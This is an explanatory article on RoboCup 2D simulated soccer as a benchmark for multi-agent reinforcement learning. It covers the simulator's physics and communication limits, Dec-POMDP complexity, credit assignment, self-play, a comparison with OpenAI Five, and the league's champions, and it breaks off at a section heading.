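# RoboCup simulated soccer as a test of multi-agent learning, and why full teams are hard to train end to end

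## The RoboCup challenge, the simulator and the vocabulary of learning

RoboCup is an international competition, first held in 1997, in which teams of robots or computer programs play soccer. In its simulation leagues, two teams of programs play on a virtual field. A simulator sends each program what its player can see and hear, carries out the commands the program sends back, and moves the players and the ball. Researchers use the game to study how several agents with partial views can act as a team, and whether they can learn to do so.

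In the two-dimensional league, each side has eleven players. The strongest teams rely mainly on hand-written formations, planners and routines for kicking or intercepting, with learned parts in a few places. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents learn by trial and error from rewards in a shared environment, has produced good play in smaller or simpler soccer games. In the full RoboCup simulator, however, teams run by a single learned policy have fallen short of the engineered ones. This is partly because the game is harder than its simple display suggests.

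### Why soccer

Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia first wrote about soccer-playing robots in a 1992 paper, according to RoboCup's published history. In October of that year, a group of Japanese researchers working independently held a workshop in Tokyo on grand challenges for artificial intelligence. Minoru Asada, Yasuo Kuniyoshi and Hiroaki Kitano then launched a "Robot J-League" in June 1993, named after Japan's new professional league. Within a month, so many researchers abroad had asked to take part that the organisers renamed it the Robot World Cup Initiative, or RoboCup. Itsuki Noda, at a Japanese government laboratory, was already using soccer for research on multi-agent systems, and the simulator Noda wrote became the official one. More than 40 teams came to the first tournament in Nagoya in August 1997, and 29 of them played in simulation, according to the *Introduction*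 to RoboCup's simulator manual.

Three months earlier IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess, and AI researchers wanted a new problem. Kitano, Asada and colleagues (1997) proposed soccer in *RoboCup*, an article in *AI Magazine*, and again in a version for the tournament's proceedings. In the proceedings, Kitano and colleagues described RoboCup as a "landmark project" like the Apollo programme. They argued that its goal had little direct economic value but that pursuing it would produce useful technology. They also meant it to be a standard problem on which researchers could compare theories and algorithms, as they had long done with chess.

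RoboCup's comparison of soccer with chess lists five differences. The soccer field changes while a player thinks, all players act at once instead of taking turns, and each player sees only part of the field rather than the whole position. A robot also receives raw sensor readings instead of clean symbols, and each soccer player makes its own decisions, whereas one chess program chooses every move for its side. The difference in input applies more to physical robots than to the simulation leagues, where the simulator labels each visible object for the player. RoboCup presents this abstraction as an advantage because it lets researchers work on cooperation and learning without having to deal with object recognition and hardware.

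Chess programs also had ratings, which soccer teams lacked, and Kitano and colleagues credited much of the success of computer chess to this clear measure of progress. The *RoboCup Synthetic Agent Challenge 97* set software teams three tasks (learning, teamwork and modelling the opponent) but acknowledged that judging how well a team met them would be difficult. The following year, the organisers tried to find out which teams adapted best. They played 13 teams against the 1997 champion for four half-games each, and in three of those they disabled more and more of the tested team's players. Some teams seemed to do better with fewer players, and goal difference (goals scored minus goals conceded) did not settle which team had adapted. Goal difference is still the usual measure in experiments on learning, but it means little unless the opponent is named.

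RoboCup's long-term goal is more famous than the standard problem. Kitano and colleagues wanted a robot team that could beat Brazil's World Cup side, and expected this to take "decades of efforts, if not centuries". The official goal, set out in RoboCup's *Objective*, is that by the middle of the 21st century a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots shall beat the most recent World Cup winner under FIFA's official rules. RoboCup defends the fifty-year horizon by analogy with the 50 years it counts from the invention of the digital computer to Deep Blue, and from the Wright brothers' first aircraft to the Apollo mission, though the Moon landing of 1969 came 66 years after the first flight in 1903. The 2D league's call for the 2026 tournament gives the date as 2050.

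RoboCup has two simulation leagues. In the 2D league, the players are discs on a plane and don't need to learn to walk, so the research is about decisions and teamwork. In the 3D league, they are simulated humanoid robots with joints, which have to stay on their feet while they play. The latest 3D rules (RoboCup, 2026) adopt a new simulator built on the MuJoCo physics engine, with seven players a side on a field of 55 by 36 metres.

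### One cycle of the soccer server

A program called the soccer server runs each 2D match. It advances the game in cycles of 100 milliseconds, and a regular match has two halves of 3,000 cycles each. The pitch measures 105 by 68 metres. RoboCup's *Soccer Server* (2024), the central chapter of the manual, gives the parameters that follow. Where players differ in physical ability, the figures are for the default player.

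Each player is a separate program that connects to the server over a network. According to RoboCup's *Overview* of the system, a team may connect eleven players and a coach. Players may not exchange data directly and can communicate only through the server, in short spoken messages. So during a match, no program collects what all eleven players see and decides for them.

At the start of each 100-millisecond cycle, the server sends the player a report on the player's own body: its stamina, its approximate speed, the angle of its neck, any collision, and how many commands of each kind the server has executed so far. A program can use these counts to detect that one of its commands never took effect.

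Vision involves a trade-off between how widely a player sees and how often. Since version 18 of the server, the default mode has provided a 60-degree view every cycle, a 120-degree view every second cycle or a 180-degree view every third. Michael, Obst and colleagues (2017) recorded the matches in *RoboCupSimData* on version 15.3, where the default was a 90-degree view every 150 milliseconds, out of step with the cycle. Experiments from different years therefore gave their players slightly different visual information.

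The view is a list of objects, each with a distance and direction relative to the player. The player gets no coordinates and has to work out where it is from 55 flags and goals and four lines at known positions. Distances to the ball and other players are noisy. By default, the server rounds the logarithm of the distance to the nearest 0.1, so the rounding gets coarser as objects get further away. For example, a player between about 19.1 and 21.1 metres away appears at 20.1 metres. A player can read uniform numbers up to 20 metres away, and with falling probability up to 40. Beyond that, it can tell a teammate from an opponent but not which one it is. Outside its field of view, the player senses only objects within three metres and learns only their type. Since version 18, it can also place a "focus point" up to 40 metres away, and distances are more accurate for objects near that point.

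The program's command must then arrive before the cycle ends, or the player loses that chance to act. In open play, the program may send one of five main commands per cycle.

| Command | What the program chooses | Effect and limits |
|---|---|---|
| dash | power from −100 to 100, direction from −180° to 180° | Accelerates the player: at full strength forwards, 60 per cent backwards, 40 per cent sideways |
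| turn | moment from −180 to 180 | Turns the body; the faster the player is moving, the smaller the turn |
| kick | power up to 100, direction from −180° to 180° | Accelerates the ball, if the gap between player and ball is at most 0.7 metres |
| tackle | direction from −180° to 180° | Reaches a ball up to 2 metres ahead, may fail, and leaves the player unable to move for 10 cycles |
| catch | direction from −180° to 180° | Goalkeeper only, inside its own penalty area; after a miss it must wait 5 cycles to try again |

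In the same cycle the player may also turn its neck, change the width of its view, speak, or point an arm. The numbers in the table are continuous, so a program might choose a power of 73.6 and an angle of −28.4 degrees. It has no single command for "run" or "pass" and produces each through a series of such choices.

At the end of the cycle the server applies everything at once. Leaving noise aside, each object moves according to three steps:

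- velocity for this cycle = old velocity + acceleration
- new position = old position + velocity for this cycle
- velocity carried forward = decay × velocity for this cycle

The decay is 0.4 for a player and 0.94 for the ball. A dash at full power adds 0.6 metres per cycle to a player's speed, so a player starting from rest covers 0.6 metres in the first cycle, 0.84 in the second and 0.94 in the third. The player's speed levels off at one metre per cycle, or ten metres per second. The ball's top speed is three metres per cycle, from which it rolls about 50 metres before stopping. The server adds random noise to each movement, up to 10 per cent of the speed for players and 5 per cent for the ball, and adds further noise to kicks.

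If several players kick the ball in the same cycle, the server adds their kicks together and caps the result. It then separates overlapping objects and reverses their velocities, cutting their speed to a tenth. Next, an automatic referee checks for goals, offside and balls out of play. Finally, the server updates the players' stamina.

Stamina limits how much a player can run. A player starts each half with 8,000 units, uses 100 on a full-power forward dash and regains up to 45 per cycle. If it sprints without a pause, it falls below 2,400 units after about ten seconds. Its recovery rate then starts to drop and does not return to normal until the next half. A player can regain at most 130,600 units in a half, which together with the initial 8,000 is enough for 1,386 full-power dashes in 3,000 cycles. A player that chases every ball will therefore be slow when it needs to be fast, perhaps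 minutes later.

The players also differ physically. Before each match the server generates 18 player types, including the default, and offers the same set to both teams. Types trade one ability for another, so a type that accelerates harder recovers stamina more slowly, and one with a longer reach kicks less accurately. A team may use each type only once, so its ten outfield players are all of different types. Because the set also changes from match to match, learned kicking or running has to work across many types.

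The simulator restricts how much players can tell each other. A message has at most ten characters, and both teammates and opponents can hear it within 50 metres. With the parameters in the manual, a player hears at most one message from each team per cycle. If several teammates speak at once, the server picks one message at random, unless the listener has fixed its attention on a particular speaker. Davin, Riley and Veloso counted 73 permitted characters and designed an encoding that uses all of them, since plain words would waste most of the space. Ten characters from a set of 73 hold about 62 bits, which is enough for a couple of positions and a label but far too little for a player's full model of the field.

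The coach receives the exact positions of all players and the ball, but its communication with the players is limited and delayed. It chooses player types and can make up to three substitutions after kick-off. According to RoboCup's *Coach* chapter, the rules restrict its messages to prevent it from controlling the players centrally. In open play, it may send one message of each of three kinds in the standard coaching language every 300 cycles, and the players hear it 50 cycles (five seconds) later. Advice on marking or formation can still be useful after that delay, but an instruction to pass would arrive too late.

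### A pass, cycle by cycle

Suppose player 8 has the ball at rest against the front of its body, and player 11 is 19.5 metres away, 30 degrees to the left. Player 8 last saw player 11 a few cycles ago, in a wide view. It now narrows its view to 60 degrees and turns its neck left, losing sight of the right side of the field. The simulator's next visual message puts player 11 at 20.1 metres, but player 8 cannot tell whether the true distance is 19.5 or 21 metres.

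It decides on a pass that will cover 20 metres. If the ball leaves at 2 metres per cycle, the decay of 0.94 brings it there in about 15 cycles, by which time it has slowed to 0.8 metres per cycle. The effect of a kick depends on where the ball lies:

acceleration = 0.027 × power × (1 − 0.25 × angle/180° − 0.25 × gap/0.7)

Here the angle is between the player's body and the ball, and the gap is the distance in metres between their edges. When the ball touches the front of the body, the bracket equals 1 and number 8 needs a power of 74. If the ball were at the player's side, with a gap of 0.35 metres, the same pass would need a power of 99. A harder pass might need more than one kick. A perfect kick adds 2.7 metres per cycle to the ball's speed, so a player who wants a stationary ball to reach the limit of 3 has to kick twice, first nudging the ball into a better position.

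The ball's speed also affects whether number 11 can receive it. Number 11 can kick the ball when it is inside a circle about 2.2 metres across, centred on the player. At 0.8 metres per cycle, the ball stays in that circle for two or three cycles. At three metres per cycle, it can cross the whole circle between the end of one cycle and the end of the next, so number 11 never gets a chance to kick it.

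In the same cycle as the kick, number 8 says ten characters that encode "pass, number 11, this spot". Number 11 hears them if it is attending to number 8. Otherwise it may hear another teammate, or have to notice the moving ball itself. Number 11 estimates where it can meet the ball and turns towards that point. The simulator divides the requested turn moment by (1 + 5 × speed), so a player who has just been sprinting can turn only about 60 degrees in one cycle and needs two for a sharp change of direction. Number 11 then dashes, correcting its course as new views arrive, because noise has pushed the ball slightly off the line either player computed.

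In the 15 cycles before the ball arrives, an opponent who starts from rest, facing the right way, can run about 14 metres. Whether the pass is safe therefore depends on where the defenders will be a second and a half after the kick, and number 8 looked away from half of them to measure the distance to number 11.

### The vocabulary of learning

Everything number 8 did could come from hand-written rules or from a learned *policy*. A policy maps what a player has observed to its next action, and today it is usually a neural network. Because one view leaves so much out, the network often also receives some memory of earlier observations. Learning means adjusting the network's parameters so that play earns more *reward*, a number the researcher defines. The natural reward in soccer is +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. Since goals are rare, many researchers also reward intermediate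 progress, such as moving the ball forward, a practice known as *reward shaping*.

The learner tries to increase the sum of future rewards, and usually applies *discounting*, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. With r for the reward at each step and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the sum from time t onwards is

G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

The choice of γ has large effects at ten steps per second. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a goal scored 15 cycles after a pass keeps 86 per cent of its value at the time of the pass. A goal scored one minute later, after 600 cycles, keeps about a quarter of one per cent. Raising γ to 0.999 increases that to 55 per cent, but G then also reflects more of the chance events in that minute. A *value function* estimates G from a given situation, so a learner can use it to judge an action before a goal is scored. If the situation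 after a pass has a higher value than the one before, the pass was probably good. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which player's action, and at which moment, earned a reward that the whole team shares.

A learning team needs opponents. In *self-play*, it trains against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does and nobody has to program them. The risk is that the team learns to beat its own style of play and then meets an unfamiliar one in a real tournament.

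Designers of an eleven-player team must also choose how many policies to train. Under *parameter sharing*, all players use the same network, and every player's experience helps train it. The network often takes the uniform number or role as an extra input so that a defender and a striker can behave differently. Parameter sharing is compatible with the rule that each player run as a separate process, because each program can carry its own copy of the network and feed it only what its player has sensed.

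In *central training with decentralised execution*, the learning algorithm may use the true positions of all players and the ball during training, but in a match each policy has only its own player's observations. The soccer server supports this well. Besides the coach, there is a "trainer" program, for use only in development, which receives noise-free positions and can place the ball and players anywhere to set up an exercise. Michael and colleagues patched the server to record the 22 players' noisy local views alongside the exact state of the game, and their dataset contains both for 1,125 matches between leading teams.

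A few algorithms recur in soccer research:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) plays a batch of games with the current policy, then makes actions that turned out better than the value function predicted more likely and the rest less likely. It discourages any one update from moving the policy far, which keeps a lucky or unlucky batch from wrecking it.
- Independent PPO (IPPO) applies PPO to each player as if the others were part of the scenery, with a value function that uses only that player's observations.
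- Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) keeps the policies local in the same way but gives the value function information about the whole game during training.
- QMIX estimates, for each player, the value of every action on a finite list and combines the players' estimates into one for the team, in such a way that raising one player's value never lowers the team's. Each player can then pick its own best action and the team gets the best combination by QMIX's estimate, though a researcher must first cut continuous commands like dash and kick into steps.

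### Degrees of end-to-end learning

*End-to-end learning*, in the strict sense, means training one policy that maps the server's sensor messages to the basic commands the server accepts, with no hand-written behaviour in between. Few soccer studies do this, and many that use the phrase still use existing code for part of the task.

The usual source of such code is HELIOS-base, a simpler open-source program released by the developers of HELIOS, the team with the most 2D titles. According to *Cross Language Soccer Framework* (Zare, Sayareh and colleagues, 2024), HELIOS-base cleans the noisy observations and builds a world model from them, including a table of who can intercept the ball. It also has ready-made actions for running to a point or kicking at a chosen speed, and a planner that searches through chains of actions in attack. A researcher can replace any of these parts with a learned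 one and keep the others.

On the output side there are three common levels, and number 8's pass looks different at each.

At the level of **simulator commands**, the policy itself outputs each command, such as a neck turn followed by a kick with power 74 and direction −30 degrees. It must learn through practice how fast a ball slows down and how the ball's position relative to the player weakens a kick. It isn't limited to passes that a programmer thought of, but it can spend thousands of cycles on useless movements at the start of training.

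At the level of **named soccer actions**, the policy chooses an action such as "pass to number 11" or "run to this point", and a fixed routine works out the powers and angles, over several cycles if necessary. The policy still decides what the player does throughout the match, but the routines limit how well it can play. For example, if the pass routine always aims at a teammate's feet, the policy cannot learn to pass into space.

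When the learned part makes a **choice among hand-written behaviours**, existing code runs the player most of the time and calls the learned part at particular moments. For example, the planner might generate six passes and a dribble, each already checked for safety, and a network picks one. This makes the team a *hybrid team*, in which hand-written code calls learned components for particular decisions or skills.

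A policy's inputs can vary independently of its actions. A policy that sends raw dashes and kicks but reads the HELIOS-base world model does not have to locate itself or remember unseen players. One that reads the exact state of the game avoids partial observation altogether, but would be illegal in a tournament. Zare and colleagues' framework uses named actions. It passes the world model to a program in Python or another language, receives high-level actions back, and leaves the time-critical computation to HELIOS-base in C++, because Python, which most machine-learning tools use, is too slow to do all of it within a cycle.

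## What theory says about learning a full match

In planning theory, a soccer team of eleven separate programs is a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process* (Dec-POMDP), a model of agents that share one reward but act on different, incomplete information. Exact planning in a Dec-POMDP is extremely hard in the worst case, but soccer may be easier than the worst case. Rough calculations from the rules of the game are a better guide to how hard it is for a team to learn.

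### Soccer as a Dec-POMDP

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) defined the Dec-POMDP by extending two older models. In a Markov decision process (MDP), one agent sees the exact state of its world and chooses an action. The state and action together determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state. A decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP) has several agents, each with its own observations and actions.

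| Part of the model | In RoboCup soccer |
|---|---|
| States | Position, speed and direction of the ball and every player, plus stamina, score and time |
| Actions, one set per agent | The player's commands, including where it looks and what it says |
| Transition probabilities, given the state and all agents' actions | The soccer server's physics, noise and refereeing |
| Observations, one set per agent | The player's view, its body report and any message it hears |
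| Reward, the same for all agents | +1 for a goal scored, −1 for a goal conceded |
| Horizon | 6,000 cycles |

A *local policy* maps everything one player has observed so far to its next action, and a *joint policy* is a set of eleven local policies, one for each player. The planner searches for the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. As in central training with decentralised execution, the planner may compute all eleven local policies together before kick-off.

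The table leaves out the opponents. If they follow a fixed program, their behaviour can be treated as part of the transition probabilities. If they also learn, the match has to be treated as a game between two teams, and a team's best joint policy is defined only against a specified opponent.

### The worst case

Bernstein and colleagues studied how hard it is to decide whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy that earns a total reward of at least K, for horizons shorter than the number of states. With one agent that sees everything, a computer can decide this in polynomial time. With one agent and partial observations, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. With two or more agents, they proved that the problem is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. So no polynomial-time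 method exists, and exact methods most likely need doubly exponential time, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

A small example shows how such numbers arise. Two players each receive one of two observations and choose one of two actions at each step, for ten steps. Each player can have 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 different observation histories. A local policy specifies an action for each history, so each player has 2^2046, or about 10^616, possible local policies. A single agent acting alone has just as many, but it can replace its history with a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible state, and plan from that. This doesn't work for a team, because the right action for player 8 also depends on what player 11 has seen, which player 8 doesn't know.

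The proof illustrates the same point with a tiling puzzle. The task is to decide whether tiles can cover a huge square floor when only certain types may lie next to each other. In the matching control problem, each of two agents is told one randomly chosen position on the floor and names a tile for it. They lose a point if their two answers could not belong to one correct floor. Neither knows the other's position, so they can be sure of losing nothing only if both policies encode the same correct tiling of the whole floor. Anyone who could solve the control problem could therefore solve the puzzle, which was already known to be NEXP-complete.

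None of this proves that soccer is intractable. The theorem is about the whole class of Dec-POMDPs as problem size grows, while soccer is one problem of fixed size, and nobody has shown that it contains anything like the tiling puzzle. A team also only needs to beat the opponents it meets, and a policy far from optimal may be enough for that.

Special structure can make a problem far easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem becomes NP-complete when each agent's movements and observations are independent of the others' and the agents' combined observations reveal the full state. If the agents also share a single goal state and every action costs the same, it becomes P-complete, and so solvable in polynomial time. Soccer doesn't meet these conditions because all the players contest one ball, although two players at opposite ends of the field are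 nearly independent for a few seconds.

Hand-written teams are joint policies, and they run as ordinary programs that respond within a tenth of a second. Good joint policies therefore exist and are compact. The practical difficulty is finding one by trial and error.

### Joint choices

*R2D-RL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects the soccer server to modern learning software and gives each player 16 named actions: tackle, intercept, shoot, hold, catch, three kinds of pass, dribbling in four directions, and moving in four directions. Eleven players choosing one action each can produce 16^11, or about 1.8 × 10^13, combinations in every cycle.

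That figure overstates the problem because most actions are unavailable at any given moment. When a player has the ball but no shot available, it has up to eight options, and each of its ten teammates usually has four. That leaves 8 × 4^10, or about 8.4 million, combinations. No program has to search through them, because each player's policy chooses only from its own list.

The harder part is that the value of one player's choice depends on what the others do. Suppose a pass into space is worth +1 if the winger runs onto it and −1 if the winger stays put, and keeping the ball is worth 0. Passing is better than keeping the ball only if the winger runs more than half the time. Early in training the winger might run one time in ten, which makes the average value of the pass 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The passer learns to keep the ball, and the winger's runs then use up stamina for no benefit. The pair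 would gain if both changed, but a player who changes alone does worse. Qin and colleagues suggest that the way QMIX combines the players' values may suit such cases poorly.

### Horizon

How far ahead a learner effectively looks depends on its discount factor γ. A common measure is

H = (time per step) / (1 − γ)

which Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) used in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, their account of a video-game program called OpenAI Five. At ten steps per second, γ = 0.99 looks ahead about 10 seconds and γ = 0.999 about 100 seconds. A match lasts ten minutes, and a horizon that long would need γ of about 0.9998.

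A ten-second horizon is long enough for an attack but not for managing stamina. A longer horizon adds noise. If the reward at each step has independent noise of equal variance, the variance of the discounted sum is proportional to 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 50 for γ = 0.99 and 500 for γ = 0.999. Smit (2022), in *Scaling multi-agent reinforcement learning to eleven aside simulated robot soccer*, argues for this reason that looking further ahead isn't always better. Aiming to score goals is almost as good as aiming to win the match, and goals come sooner. The argument is sound for most of a match but weaker near the end, when a team one goal up should play differently from a team one goal down.

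### Exploration

A learner can reinforce good play only after producing some by chance. Suppose a player kicks in a random direction with random power, and a teammate stands still 20 metres away. The teammate's kicking circle, 2.2 metres across, covers about 6 of the 360 degrees. Only powers above about 42 out of 100 carry the ball that far, so the pass has about a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the teammate. The chance of three passes in a row is one in a million, and of five in a row one in ten billion, even with no opponents on the field. A team that kicked the ball 500 times a match would complete three in a row about once in 2,000 matches. Three teammates at that distance, in different directions, would raise the chance of three in a row to about 27 in a million.

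Random players are much more likely to complete several passes in a row with named actions than with basic commands, because a hand-written routine picks the receiver and aims. If 60 per cent of randomly chosen passes arrived, players would complete three in a row 22 per cent of the time and five in a row 8 per cent of the time. The choice of interface therefore affects how well a team plays even before learning starts. Over 3,000 steps against HELIOS-base, Qin and colleagues' random players lost by an average of 19 goals with named actions and 31 with basic commands.

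A run of good passes brings no reward unless it ends in a goal. A beginner that concedes often and never scores learns only from being punished for conceding, which teaches it little about how to attack. Reward shaping is the usual remedy, but the researcher must know in advance what progress looks like.

### Credit

Credit assignment gets harder as a team grows. If the team's return is the sum of eleven independent contributions with equal variance, each player accounts for 1/11 of the variance, and the correlation between one player's contribution and the team's return is only 0.30. A learner would then need eleven times as many matches to measure the effect of a change in one player's behavior as precisely as it could if the teammates added no noise. Real contributions are not independent, since a good pass makes a good shot more likely, so 1/11 is only a rough guide.

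Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, derived a more general result for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. These methods use sampled play to estimate the direction in which to change a policy's parameters. Kuba and colleagues compared an estimator whose value function takes in every agent's action with one whose value function averages over what the others do. For n agents, they proved that

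extra variance ≤ (n − 1) × (εB)² / (1 − γ²)

Here ε is the largest difference one agent's action can make compared with its average action, and B measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to its parameters. The factor n − 1 is 1 for a pair of players and 10 for a soccer team. The horizon factor 1/(1 − γ²) appears again, so a large team and a long horizon multiply each other's effect on the bound.

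An algorithm called COMA can lower this upper bound by subtracting a *counterfactual baseline* from each player's result. The baseline is the average result over all the actions that player might have taken, with the teammates' actions unchanged. Kuba and colleagues proved that this removes the factor n − 1. But the proof assumes exact value estimates, and in practice a network has to learn them from the same noisy matches. The remaining variance can also be large when a single agent's action can undo its teammates' mistakes, as a goalkeeper's can.

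Kuba and colleagues derived the baseline with the lowest possible variance and tested a practical version of it with multi-agent PPO. It cut the variation in the size of the updates by two thirds in one StarCraft battle, but by only 9 per cent in a simulated running task where six agents controlled one body. A better baseline can therefore reduce the credit problem, but how much depends heavily on the task.

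### Teammates and opponents that change

A Dec-POMDP has fixed transition probabilities, but the probabilities that a single player faces change as the other players learn. The result of number 8's pass depends on how number 11 tends to react, and every training update changes that tendency. The problem is therefore *non-stationary* for number 8, whose past experience comes from playing with teammates who behaved differently.

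PPO limits the damage a bad update can do by curbing large changes to the policy, often once an action's probability has changed by 20 per cent. Small changes compound across a team, however. If a move needs all eleven players and each becomes 20 per cent more likely to do its part, the move becomes 1.2^11, or about 7.4, times as likely. Smit describes a failure called *policy collapse*, in which a policy changes faster than the value function can follow, so the value estimates go out of date. Updates based on those estimates can quickly ruin a policy that had been playing well.

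Opponents that learn cause a different problem. Self-play works well in a *transitive* game, where if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, because each new version that beats the previous one also beats all earlier versions. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play implicitly assumes this property. Rock-paper-scissors lacks it. A learner that starts with rock switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, so after three updates it has made no overall progress, even though each version beat the one before it.

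Soccer might contain similar cycles. A team that presses high up the field may beat one that attacks with short passes but lose to one that plays long balls over its defenders. A short-passing team that keeps its defenders deep may deal easily with those long balls. But much of soccer is transitive, since accurate kicking beats inaccurate kicking whatever the tactics. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every game in a broad class, in which two players have symmetric roles and one's gain is the other's loss, splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In soccer, the transitive part should dominate while a team is still learning to control the ball, and cycles should matter more once both sides are competent.

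According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in two-player games where both players see everything, such as chess, but with hidden information it may oscillate and produce a policy that opponents can easily exploit.

*Fictitious play* is a classic answer, in which each new policy is the best reply to the average of all past play, not just to the latest version. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner whose history is one rock answers with paper. Paper is still the best reply to one rock and one paper, but after one rock and three papers, scissors is best. The learner keeps switching, but each run of the same move lasts longer than the one before, and the overall share of each move approaches one third. No opponent can exploit that mixture. The guarantee applies only to the average, so the latest policy may still lose badly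 to the right opponent.

A related answer is to keep a pool of opponents. In *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), a program plays the members of the pool against one another and records the results in a table. It then works out the mixture of members that no other member can beat on average, trains a new policy against that mixture and adds it to the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues tested versions of PSRO on games in which players divide limited resources among several contests, a little like spreading defenders across a field. Every version greatly outperformed plain self-play. However, PSRO requires extra matches. A pool of 20 teams has 190 pairings, so playing each pairing 100 times would take 19,000 matches before the program could train the next policy.

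### OpenAI Five and the argument from scale

OpenAI Five is the classic example used to argue that enough computing power overcomes all these obstacles. It played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public, though 29 teams beat it.

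Copies of one network with about 159 million parameters controlled the five heroes, and the network learned with PPO from self-play. It played its latest version in 80 per cent of games and older versions in the other 20 per cent. Berner and colleagues included the older versions so that the network would not forget how to handle a variety of opponents. Training against past versions resembles fictitious play, except that the latest policy, not the average policy, went on to play the matches.

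The training took 180 days, spread over ten months, and used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is a day of work at 10^15 operations per second, so the total is about 7 × 10^22 operations. This counts only the updates to the network, which accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the cost. At the peak, each update used nearly three million time steps of play. Much of the computation was done while the game and the program were still changing. A second run from scratch with the final code needed only 150 petaflop/s-days, and the system it produced beat the original in over 98 per cent of games.

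Scale was not the only ingredient. Winning earned a reward of 5, but destroying certain towers earned 4.5, and there were smaller rewards for gold, experience and health and a penalty for dying. A setting called "team spirit", τ, controlled how much the heroes shared:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

Berner and colleagues raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training, because individual rewards gave clearer signals at first. In a smaller experiment, they rewarded only wins and losses. Without reward shaping, the program still learned to beat a hand-written opponent consistently, which is a modest standard, but it needed much more play.

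The interface also made the task easier. Scripts bought items, chose which abilities to improve and controlled the courier that delivers goods, and the program supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

| | OpenAI Five | A RoboCup 2D team |
|---|---|---|
| Learning players per team | 5 | 11 |
| Decisions per match | About 20,000, one every 0.13 seconds | 6,000, one every 0.1 seconds |
| What each player observes | Nearly the same 16,000 values for all five | Its own partial, noisy view |
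| Sharing during play | The five network copies pool part of their processed observations at every step | Short spoken messages |
| Actions | 8,000 to 80,000 choices, mostly an order plus a target | Continuous dashes, turns and kicks |

The result on long horizons transfers best to soccer. OpenAI Five's games had over three times as many decisions as a soccer match, and play improved further when Berner and colleagues continued training with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes. The length of a soccer match is therefore not a barrier in itself. Shared parameters and practice against past versions should also transfer, since neither depends on the rules of Dota 2.

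The Dota 2 success is weaker evidence about learning with decentralised information. All five heroes received almost the same observations, because a team in Dota 2 shares its vision, and the copies of the network exchanged features during play. In the terms of Bernstein and colleagues, this is close to a single agent with partial observations that controls five bodies. RoboCup forbids that arrangement, so its players have to guess what their teammates know when they act. Soccer also has fewer natural intermediate rewards. Dota 2 counts gold and experience for each hero, but no soccer statistic so directly credits a striker whose run pulls a defender out of position.

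Berner and colleagues conjectured that their methods could solve any continuous game between two opposing teams if hundreds of thousands of copies can run in parallel. Work on the soccer server has run far fewer. Qin and colleagues trained each of their full-match teams for 30 million steps, about as much play as OpenAI Five used in ten of its largest updates. Those teams lost heavily to HELIOS-base, but after so little training, their defeats do not refute the conjecture. Qin and colleagues' fastest setting for random play, with 12 matches in parallel on a 32-core processor, ran at about 436 steps per second. At that speed, collecting the play for one of OpenAI Five's largest updates would take nearly two hours.

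## Hand-designed teamwork in the 2D tournaments

People designed good joint policies for full matches long before learning algorithms came close, largely by limiting what each player had to decide. Players in the winning teams follow conventions fixed before kick-off. Most take their positions from a formation, and the player with the ball compares a short list of actions. Prokopenko and Wang (2016), in *Disruptive innovations in RoboCup 2D Soccer Simulation League*, reviewed the champions up to 2016 and found that every one combined some automation, such as planning or machine learning, with human-designed structure.

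### Champions and entries

The 2D league has held 29 world championships, one a year from 1997 to 2026 except in 2020. The winners and runners-up below come from RoboCup's *Tournament Champions*.

| Team | Country | Champion | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-Humboldt | Germany | 1997 | 1998 |
| CMUnited | United States | 1998, 1999 | |
| FC Portugal | Portugal | 2000 | |
| TsinghuAeolus | China | 2001, 2002 | 2003 |
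| UvA Trilearn | Netherlands | 2003 | |
| STEP | Russia | 2004 | |
| Brainstormers | Germany | 2005, 2007, 2008 | 2000, 2001, 2004, 2006 |
| WrightEagle | China | 2006, 2009, 2011, 2013–2015 | 2005, 2007, 2008, 2010, 2012 |
| HELIOS | Japan | 2010, 2012, 2017, 2018, 2022–2025 | 2009, 2011, 2013, 2015, 2016, 2019, 2021, 2026 |
| Gliders | Australia | 2016 | 2014 |
| Fractals | Australia | 2019 | |
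| Cyrus | Iran, later Canada | 2021 | 2018, 2022–2024 |
| YuShan | China | 2026 | 2025 |

In 2026 YuShan, from Anhui University of Technology, beat HELIOS in the final and ended its run of four titles. HELIOS has played in 16 of the 17 finals since 2009, and WrightEagle played in all eleven from 2005 to 2015. These records suggest that a group's accumulated code and experience matter a lot.

Entries have fallen from 36 teams in 1998 to 9 in 2025. A limit on places probably caused part of the early drop, since exactly 24 teams played each year from 1999 to 2004, and Michael and Obst (2017), in *BetaRun Soccer Simulation League Team*, give 24 as the number that qualify. The later decline has some other cause. RoboCup (2023) drew 14 teams into groups in 2023, and 10 played the year after. RoboCup (2025) listed 15 qualified teams for 2025, so six did not take part. Nakashima and Lopes (2026),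 in *Qualification results*, accepted 13 teams for 2026 and four more on condition that they revised their papers. Qualified teams often stay away, so the 2026 list does not show whether the decline has stopped.

### Agreements, roles and formations

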